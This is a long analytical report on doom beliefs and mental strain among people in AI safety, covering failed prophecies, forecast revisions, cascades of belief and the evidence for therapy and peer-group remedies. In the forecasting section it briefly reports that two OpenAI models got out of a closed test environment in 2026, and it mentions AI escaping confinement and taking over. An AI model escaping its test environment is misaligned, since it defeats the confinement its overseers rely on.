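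Another writer on the EA Forum compared the fear of AI to a messianic prophecy. In both, a godlike being is coming, perhaps soon, and people will live in heaven on earth if they prepare correctly and perish if they don't. The sociologist James Hughes uses "millennialist" for such beliefs, in which a coming utopia or catastrophe will transform everything. He warns that they often come with biases, such as treating either outcome as certain, becoming fatalistic, or trusting a chosen few to save everyone.

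The failure of past religious predictions is weak evidence about AI, because one can get almost any answer by choosing the right comparison. One post compared the "most important century" claim to religious predictions of the end, which have all failed so far, and this seems to give the claim poor odds. Readers responded with other comparisons. A physicist in 1942 could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, and a doctor in January 2020 that a new disease might kill millions. In 1519, an Aztec who had heard priests wrongly predict disaster for years might have ignored a scout's report of strangers in giant boats. The writer replied that the post was meant only to point out how messianic the claim sounds, not to talk anyone out of worrying.

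The comparison is more useful for finding specific mistakes. One reader suggested that people may focus on a single superintelligent being that turns on its makers because the story is familiar. They may then neglect duller possibilities, such as many AI systems gradually pushing people out of the economy. Familiarity may also explain the assumption that AI must turn out either extremely well or extremely badly.

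Moynihan, a historian of ideas about extinction, takes a similar view in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. Late medieval theologians distinguished what God had chosen to do from everything an all-powerful God could do, including terrible things. Moynihan sees a similar distinction between aligned and unaligned superintelligence. He still thinks the risks are real, and he thinks the comparison is weaker for extinction, because a religious apocalypse fulfills the universe's moral order, whereas extinction leaves nobody to care about morality. The hopeful side of the AI story is closer to religion. Some people expect an aligned AI to answer every question and end every disagreement, much as Christians expected a thousand years of happiness.

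### Did the flood believers double down?

Many people's idea of how believers react to a failed prophecy comes from the book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956). The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. When neither the saucers nor the flood came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, her followers then believed more firmly and began to look for converts. The psychologists attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events.

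*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly unsealed archives to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. The group sought converts well before December. One leading member, a doctor, sent out press releases and lost his job at a university health centre after trying to convert student patients. After the date passed, Martin recanted and the group broke up. The researchers had also faked psychic messages, and Riecken, who posed as a spiritual authority, later admitted he had "precipitated" the climax of the study.

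Several other studies fit Kelly's version. A failed prediction left a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, and failed predictions also made Jehovah's Witnesses less successful at recruiting. Two influential reviews concluded that religious groups often survive such failures, but Kelly replies that surviving groups are easier to find and study. Of the five groups that one review counted as survivors, two had broken up immediately, one had lost many members, and the fate of another is unknown.

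Not everyone accepts that this overturns the theory, according to a report quoted in *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025). People in general may well rationalise failed beliefs even if Martin's followers didn't. But her group is no longer good evidence that people in AI safety would cling to a forecast after it failed. If Kelly is right, many believers do give up when the date passes. Martin's followers had an unusually clear test, though, because she had predicted a flood on a particular day. Most AI forecasters spread their probabilities over many years, so they can't be proved wrong on any single day.

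### A date for second thoughts

In mid-2025 Valentine, who co-founded CFAR and left it in 2018, proposed January 2028 as a date to reassess. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that if the situation then feels basically as it did in 2025, people should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, in which an investor decides in advance to sell if the price falls to a certain level.

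Valentine accepts that AI could be dangerous, but suspects that much of the desperation comes from older emotional pain. On this theory, talk of doom is like a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting any higher. AGI always seems close, and whenever a predicted date passes, people choose a slightly later one. Valentine, who admits to having used fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug", grew up with parents who shrugged off warnings about overpopulation, the Y2K computer bug, climate change and the end of the Mayan calendar. Dismissing all of these alike overlooks that climate change is real and that programmers fixed a lot of software before 2000.

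Fixing a date in advance is fair to both sides. After a quiet year, believers can always explain why the danger is still coming, and sceptics can say they knew it wasn't. If both have written down what they expect and what would change their minds, neither can adjust the forecast to fit the result.

A good test also needs a date by which the two sides expect different things. One commenter said that most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032–2037 the most likely period, so seeing no dramatic change by 2028 would hardly count against them. Another thought 2032 or 2034 would be better, since growth in computing power should have slowed by then. Suppose a believer gives dramatic change by January 2028 a 30% chance and a sceptic gives it 5%. That date would then test the sceptic's view much better than the believer's. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should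 become 86% confident in the believer's view if the change comes, but should only drop to 42% if it doesn't.

Valentine hadn't realised that most forecasts were so late, but replied that waiting another decade could mean a lot of pointless suffering. Valentine also cared less about the exact timing than about how to tell whether the sense of doom comes from the facts or from emotional distress. Nobody in the discussion found a good way to tell. A widely read warning may also lead people to act, in which case a quiet 2028 could mean that the warning had worked.

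### How the test looks in December 2026

Valentine chose the date because one detailed scenario would have come true or not by then. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named 2027 as the single most likely year for AGI, though they thought it would probably come somewhat later. If fear alone drove such forecasts, the dates should keep moving later. They moved later in 2025 but earlier again in 2026, as the table shows for some of the same forecasters. Only rows about the same milestone are directly comparable.

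| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AGI | Kokotajlo: 50% by the end of 2028, about a year later than before |
| Around January 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Kokotajlo: 50% by late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI that can replace a company's programmers | Kokotajlo: 50% by mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
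| November 2026 | AI that can replace a company's researchers | All the authors of the update: likely during 2027 |

They gave reasons for the changes. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, on the measures it could quantify. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had improved faster than they expected. By autumn METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario, but they published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain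 errors.

These authors were assessing their own work, so outside assessments are useful. Forecasters at FutureSearch studied the models behind the scenario in 2025 and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. A year later, they wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions "seem scarily close to our reality". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Those who had overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and only slightly.

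AI has already improved so much that January 2028 is very unlikely to feel like mid-2025, so Valentine's condition for a rethink will probably not be met, at least as far as the technology is concerned. But the proposal doesn't separate progress from harm, so both sides could claim to have been right if AI were far better and no disaster had happened. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* recommends that people who keep postponing a forecast rethink it from the fundamentals. People whose forecast is coming true early could do the same, since success gives them little reason to check the untested parts.

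### Warnings that spread by repetition

Jacob Coxon's resignation posts drew more than 100 million views in September 2026, far more than earlier warnings like his. Jan Leike's post about OpenAI's neglect of safety got 6.1 million views when he left the company in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about one million. In the Fortune article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) points out that most Americans had meanwhile turned against new data centres, so the public was more willing to listen.

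Another, less flattering explanation in the article is what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade. People find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more often. In a related process, the information cascade, people sensibly copy those who spoke before them and so stop adding evidence of their own.

A simple model shows that a large consensus can rest on very little evidence. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way two times out of three. People announce their opinions in turn. If the first two both say the claim is true, the third should agree even if their own evidence points the other way, because it is outnumbered two to one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so a thousand people may agree on the strength of two people's evidence.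 When the first two agree, they are right four times as often as they are wrong, so the whole group is wrong one time in five.

The colleagues who backed Coxon had worked inside the same company and knew things the public didn't, so they weren't simply copying him. Most of the people who shared his posts had no such knowledge. People in effective altruism can also adopt a view without evidence of their own. One EA Forum member asked people why AI was such a large risk, and often one of the first answers was that many smart people were worried about it. It is reasonable for a busy person to rely on that, but anyone who later counts the worried people will count the same evidence several times.

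The warning may still be true, since, as Lichtenberg notes, a cascade can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. Dismissal can spread in the same way. For years most academics ignored or laughed at the idea of human-level AI, and a young researcher who joined in may never have looked at the evidence either.

### Right about AI, but about the danger?

Some early believers foresaw the progress of AI much better than the experts who laughed at them. A LessWrong writer recalls old interviews with about a dozen AI experts, of whom only Jürgen Schmidhuber shared Yudkowsky's view that human-level AI could arrive within their lifetimes. The writer didn't take the idea seriously either until about 2018, and now calls this a mistake. Some believers also revised their forecasts as the evidence changed. In the mid-2000s, one commenter on Valentine's proposal had predicted superintelligence for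 2035–2045. By 2018 they had become more doubtful because nothing like ChatGPT existed, and they returned to their old forecast after it appeared.

This record is a good reason to take the same people seriously about what AI will be able to do next, but a weaker reason to trust them about catastrophe. Much of MIRI's early work was about an ideal reasoner pursuing a fixed goal, which doesn't much resemble the models that companies have since trained with deep learning, so some of the old worries may not apply to them. Two OpenAI models reportedly got out of a closed test environment in 2026. This fits the old warning that AI might escape confinement, though it falls far short of AI taking over the world.

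The absence of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against the forecasts. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and one safe year hardly counts against that. Someone evenly split between a 10% risk and no risk at all would, after ten safe years, still give the 10% estimate a 47% chance of being right. If the disaster did happen, nobody would be left to confirm the forecast. Evidence about the danger therefore has to come from smaller events, such as whether the methods that keep today's models under control still work on much more capable ones. Forecasts of lock-in are even harder to check, because a regime that has lasted fifty years could still fall later.

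## What have members tried against the strain, and does it work?

People who find the belief hard to live with have tried to change their attitudes and feel less responsible, and have turned to therapy, peer groups and changes at work. Therapy and medication have the strongest evidence, but most of it comes from patients who weren't worried about AI. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial of any of these remedies on people who work in AI safety.

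### Keeping the belief and changing the attitude

In *Call to Vigilance*, the last post of his "most important century" series, Karnofsky declined to make the usual call to action because it was often unclear whether an action would help or do harm. He asked readers to do whatever seemed clearly good today and otherwise to get into a better position to act later, for instance by learning about AI, meeting other interested people or moving towards a relevant career. He contrasted the excitement of someone who spots a billion-dollar business idea with his own reaction to the most important century, which was to feel slightly like vomiting and to want to sit down and think.

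This lets people take the claim seriously without having to act on it immediately. But vigilance can become a problem too, and therapists already see clients in the field who feel constantly alarmed. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day, and he told 80,000 Hours that people who work on AI should pick a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. Once they trust that they will hear about anything important, they can stop watching for it.

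Journalists sometimes ask Yudkowsky how he is coping with the end of the world. He gave his full answer in *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), though he expected it to help almost nobody. He thinks the character who goes mad as doom approaches is a cliché, and he refuses to act that way. He remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. He also decides to stay sane, which partly means not telling himself that a breakdown would be natural.

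He recalls someone who believed, years ago, that they were about to build human-level AI. After meeting Yudkowsky, this person began to agonise over having almost destroyed the world. They had been nowhere near it, but he rolled his eyes because they had found "a new way of being the story's subject", since guilt can keep a person at the centre of events as well as pride can.

People can despair without being dramatic, though. Kaj Sotala replied that people may not know what a sane response would be. Someone who found meaning in leaving a mark on the world has to find another purpose if they expect the world to end. Another reader, who had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about extinction, said the suggestion to just not do that had helped him. Yudkowsky makes an exception for people whose brain chemistry has gone wrong. He thinks medication would probably help them faster and more effectively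 than clearer thinking. This exception matters because some people in the community have had psychotic breakdowns, which nobody can prevent by deciding to stay sane.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, thinks many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" that they try to match to the state of the world. He says it has too few settings to represent the troubles of billions of people, and if it could, it would be stuck at the maximum. He suggests tying it to the task at hand instead, so that people become grim when the work gets hard and relax when they can. One reader had trouble relaxing on command and asked how others did it. Someone suggested choosing an activity in advance and starting it as soon as there was free time, before the sadness could take over.

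Sarah, who writes the Substack newsletter Longer Ramblings, divides her life between a Fast World, which AI will transform within a few years, and a Slow World, in which there is always next year. She thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World and live in the Slow World. If a friend gets engaged, she wants to imagine decades of happy marriage, because that is what it means to be happy for them. She warns that people who expect a transformation that others don't can become self-important and start to pity anyone with a five-year plan.

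Sarah admits that living in the Slow World is a form of denial. Greenberg recommends nearly the opposite, accepting that the worst may happen and still working hard to prevent it. He compares this to the situation of a patient who will probably die within a year. A patient who accepts the danger can still do everything possible to survive, while one who denies it may not seek treatment and may have to keep fighting off the thought. Sarah's denial is safer than the patient's because she sets it aside during working hours.

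In *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, Scammell and DivineMango (2022) collected many posts offering varied advice and warned that an approach that is great for one person may be bad for another. For example, they suggest writings on heroic responsibility to readers who feel helpless, but add that readers who already feel overburdened may crumble under them.

### Taking a smaller share of the responsibility

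Other advice challenges people's beliefs about their own part in the century, rather than the belief that it is the most important one. A campaigner at PauseAI US, which wants to pause the development of more powerful AI, argues that if AI destroys the world, it won't be the campaigners' fault, and they may have had no way to prevent it. Refusing to live a normal life has no effect on the danger, though it can feel like a way of fighting it.

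According to the campaigner, some people tell themselves they only have to keep going for three years, because by then they will have either succeeded or died. They can become so burnt out that they see an advantage in dying. Their urgency also makes them less effective, because they hope for a viral video instead of spending three to six years building a protest movement.

A reader asked whether this meant giving up on the possibility that AI will become dangerous very soon. The campaigner replied that people who panic about it may not be doing real work on it, and that if nothing they could do would help within three years, they should do something that takes longer. That is good advice for someone organising protests, but a researcher who can find a flaw in a new model this month has a reason to hurry.

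The reassurance that nobody can save the world alone is true for almost everyone, but it is less comforting for the head of a leading AI company, who has an unusual amount of influence.

People can also ease the pressure by admitting that they care about other things. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) argued that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are sure you have chosen the right thing. Effective altruists want to do the most good, but they can't reliably define or measure good and often disagree about what it is. Karnofsky worried most about honesty and trust, but he also expected a strict maximiser to be a bad friend and a narrow thinker.

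At the time, he thought most effective altruists avoided these problems because they were reasonable people with mixed values. After FTX collapsed two months later, he wrote that he would be less reassuring. One commenter had objected that most of the pressure on members is already towards moderation, since they want to be liked, to have ordinary family lives and to avoid embarrassing the movement.

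People can live moderately and still feel guilty about it, so the commenter may be right only about how members behave. Greenberg thinks people who have to justify everything by its impact end up deceiving themselves, saying they see their friends because it makes them more effective when they really just value their friends. Rodriguez said she had to grieve for the part of herself that wanted to work 80-hour weeks before she could go ahead with having a child.

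### Why weighing the evidence may not help

A therapist may treat these fears with an exercise designed for other kinds of fear. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. Suppose a client is anxious because a friend hasn't replied to a text. The therapist helps them identify the thought behind the anxiety, perhaps that the friend no longer likes them, and asks for the evidence on each side. Clients often feel better because their thinking has become more realistic.

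Greenberg considers this "really unhelpful" for people who fear extinction, because most of them have already weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is real. Someone who has spent two years arriving at a 10% chance of catastrophe is unlikely to change their mind after an hour with a therapist who knows less about AI. Even if the estimate fell to 1%, it would still be frightening. The client may also decide that the therapist isn't taking them seriously and stop going.

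The exercise can still work on other thoughts. Greenberg thinks anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, so a client who feels hopeless may benefit from looking at the evidence again. A client can also examine the belief that taking Sunday off would let everyone down, which is much easier to check than a forecast about AI.

A therapist can ask whether a fear is useful instead of whether it is accurate. Greenberg borrows a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychologist who helped popularise CBT. The client imagines a dial that controls how much fear they feel, and says where they would set it. Burns had noticed that patients sometimes resist treatment because they think the therapist wants to turn the dial to zero. Rodriguez had just said that constant fear felt like the correct response to the facts. But when Greenberg asked her about the dial, she said she would turn it far down,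 though not to zero.

For people who feel hopeless, Greenberg describes a treatment called behavioural activation, which they can try without first settling whether humanity will survive. Patients list activities they used to enjoy, predict how much they would enjoy each one now, then do it and rate how much they enjoyed it. They usually enjoy it more than they predicted, which gives them a reason to do more.

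### Do peer groups add a day to the working week?

The best-documented programme made for these communities comes from Rethink Wellbeing, a charity founded in 2023. Its *We gave EAs 6 extra impactful hours per week* describes groups of five or six people who meet online for 90 minutes a week over eight weeks. A trained volunteer leads them through a CBT workbook, and a clinical psychologist supervises the volunteers. Participants pay what they can. Some work on AI safety, but the programme is open to all effective altruists.

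Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead has said that, based on previous groups, participants might gain 4–8 productive hours per week. The estimate comes from asking participants about their work and mental health before and after the programme. In 2023, the charity reported a gain of 5–9 hours among 42 people. *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) reported 8 hours, and the charity claimed about the same for 2025.

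About a third of the 8 hours in 2024 was extra time at work, an average of 2.7 hours per week. The charity added another 5.2 hours because participants rated themselves about 19% more productive while working. People who have just spent two months in a supportive group may well rate themselves more highly, especially if they joined hoping to become more productive.

The evaluation also covered only 48 of the 59 people who started, because eight dropped out and three didn't complete the survey in week 12. Even if those 11 gained nothing, the average gain among everyone who started would still be 6.4 hours, compared with 7.9 among the 48.

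The biggest weakness is the lack of a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. People tend to seek help when they are doing unusually badly, and many would improve anyway. Suppose someone averages 30 productive hours a week but applies during a bad month, when they manage only 25. Three months later they will probably be close to 30 again. A before-and-after survey would show a gain of about five hours even if the programme had done nothing.

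Rethink Wellbeing warned in its 2023 report that the evidence might not be causal, and announced a randomised trial for 2024. But in the study it registered that year, *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of a Guided Online Self-Help Program* (2024), about 150 people chose between four versions of the programme. The original version was the control, so there was no untreated group. A later evaluation covered 218 people who took the standard programme between 2023 and 2025, but it was also observational. Similar results in three consecutive years make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out natural recovery, which would happen every year.

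A better test wouldn't be hard to arrange. More than 350 people applied for the first programme, which had room for only a few dozen. The charity could have assigned places by lottery, asked everyone the same questions three months later, and then invited those who missed out to the next round. If the standard deviation of productive hours across people is 10, a trial with about 100 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of four hours.

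The programme could still be worthwhile if the real gain is much smaller. It takes about five hours a week for eight weeks, or about 40 hours in total. If participants really do work 2.7 more hours per week, they make up that time in 15 weeks. If they gain only one hour per week, they need 40 weeks, and nobody knows whether the benefit lasts that long. These sums also leave out feeling better, which is the main reason most people want treatment. Participants in 2024 rated their wellbeing about one point higher on a ten-point scale after the programme, though natural recovery could explain some of that too.

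One EA Forum reader worried that advertising higher productivity as a benefit would put more pressure on people who already felt they should produce more. The programme manager agreed that tying self-worth to productivity is bad for mental health. But she explained that some effective altruists don't think they deserve help for their own sake and are more willing to accept it if it also benefits others. The groups themselves don't emphasise productivity, and participants can use them to address the belief that they have to be productive to be worth anything.

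### Help from employers and colleagues

Individual treatment does little to change a culture in which people are admired for never resting. One EA Forum member has proposed changes including a vetted network of therapists who understand AI safety, better mental health benefits, training for managers, informal support groups, and norms that give people less credit for being "hardcore". The same person used an AI model to estimate how much of the field's work is lost to poor mental health. The result was 6–7%, with a likely range of 3–13%, which in a field of 1,100 people equals the work of about 70 at the midpoint of 6.5%. The forum member only skimmed the model's reasoning, so the figure is little more than a guess.

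The field may already have enough therapists. Two accounts suggest that people need help finding someone suitable, or encouragement to look. A professional coach counted 80 providers in a directory for effective altruists and 122 members in an online channel for coaches and therapists. Outside conferences, though, the coach had received only about a dozen inquiries from the community in nearly five years. The forum member had searched the existing lists for a therapist and hadn't found them very helpful. Employers could provide that help or encouragement, and Rethink Wellbeing has considered offering its groups to organisations as a staff benefit.

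Meetings held for other purposes can also provide support. A commenter from another safety-critical industry felt less alone with a difficult safety issue thanks to working groups where people from different companies met regularly to solve shared problems. Similar groups in AI safety could be useful for solving problems even if they didn't improve anyone's mood.

### Would calmer people work less hard?

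The belief that makes people anxious also makes them work hard, so a remedy that weakens it may reduce both the anxiety and the effort. A researcher who decides that AI probably isn't dangerous may sleep better and then take a job outside AI safety.

This objection applies to some remedies more than others. Someone who gives up reading AI news late at night can lose some of the stress and keep the belief and the motivation. Taking a smaller share of the responsibility is riskier, since feeling that their own work matters is partly why people join the field. Rodriguez thought feeling more humble would ease her guilt, but she saw that this conflicted with her organisation's encouragement to be ambitious.

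Greenberg argues that constant alarm harms performance. The body's threat response prepares people for drastic action, but it can disturb digestion and wear people down if it never stops. An Olympic athlete who cares only about winning still takes rest days, because constant full-effort training leads to injury. Greenberg considers alternating between frantic work and burnout a bad strategy even for someone whose only goal is to do good.

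He also treats productivity as the product of three factors: hours worked, output per hour, and the importance of the work. Suppose someone goes from 50 hours a week to 60, but tiredness cuts their output per hour by 20%. They produce only as much as they used to in 48 hours. If they instead used some of the time to find a project twice as important, they could double the value of their work without working longer hours.

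The argument is plausible, but it rests on analogies, and Greenberg concedes that fear and self-criticism often get results. He uses a podcast guest's term for them, "dirty fuel", because they work but do a lot of psychological harm. People are understandably afraid to give up a method that has always got them through their work. He suggests trying other motives, such as curiosity or working with a friend, on small, low-stakes tasks.

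Rethink Wellbeing's surveys provide a little direct evidence that relief from stress doesn't usually destroy motivation. After the 2024 programme, one in five participants felt more committed to effective altruism and none felt less committed, while their working hours rose. But people who lost interest may have dropped out before the final survey, and the programme never tried to make anyone doubt that the stakes were high.

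### Which remedies have the best evidence?

In Greenberg's survey, therapy, medication and talking to friends and family stood out as the most helpful remedies among people who had tried them. When asked what they would tell a similar person entering the field, many respondents recommended working at a sustainable pace, keeping relationships outside the community, and getting help at the first signs of burnout. These are recollections from a small, self-selected group, but those about therapy and medication are consistent with other research.

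The table ranks the remedies from the best tested to the least.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy and medication | Randomised trials on patients with depression or anxiety | Few people in Greenberg's survey seemed to have either disorder |
| Rethink Wellbeing's peer groups | Participants' ratings before and after, in three successive years | No untreated comparison group |
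| Friends and a life outside the community | Survey respondents' recollections and advice | People who are already doing better may find it easier to keep up friendships |
| New attitudes and a smaller share of responsibility | Personal accounts | Readers whom the advice didn't help may say nothing |
| Staff benefits, trained managers and new norms | Proposals and a few anecdotes | Nobody has measured the results in AI safety |

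A remedy with a low ranking hasn't been tested well, so it could still turn out to be the most effective. None of the forum member's proposals deals with short contracts, for instance, although some of the distress probably comes from having to apply for a new position every few months. A funder could test this by giving randomly chosen fellows two years of funding instead of six months, then comparing their mental health with that of the other fellows a year later.
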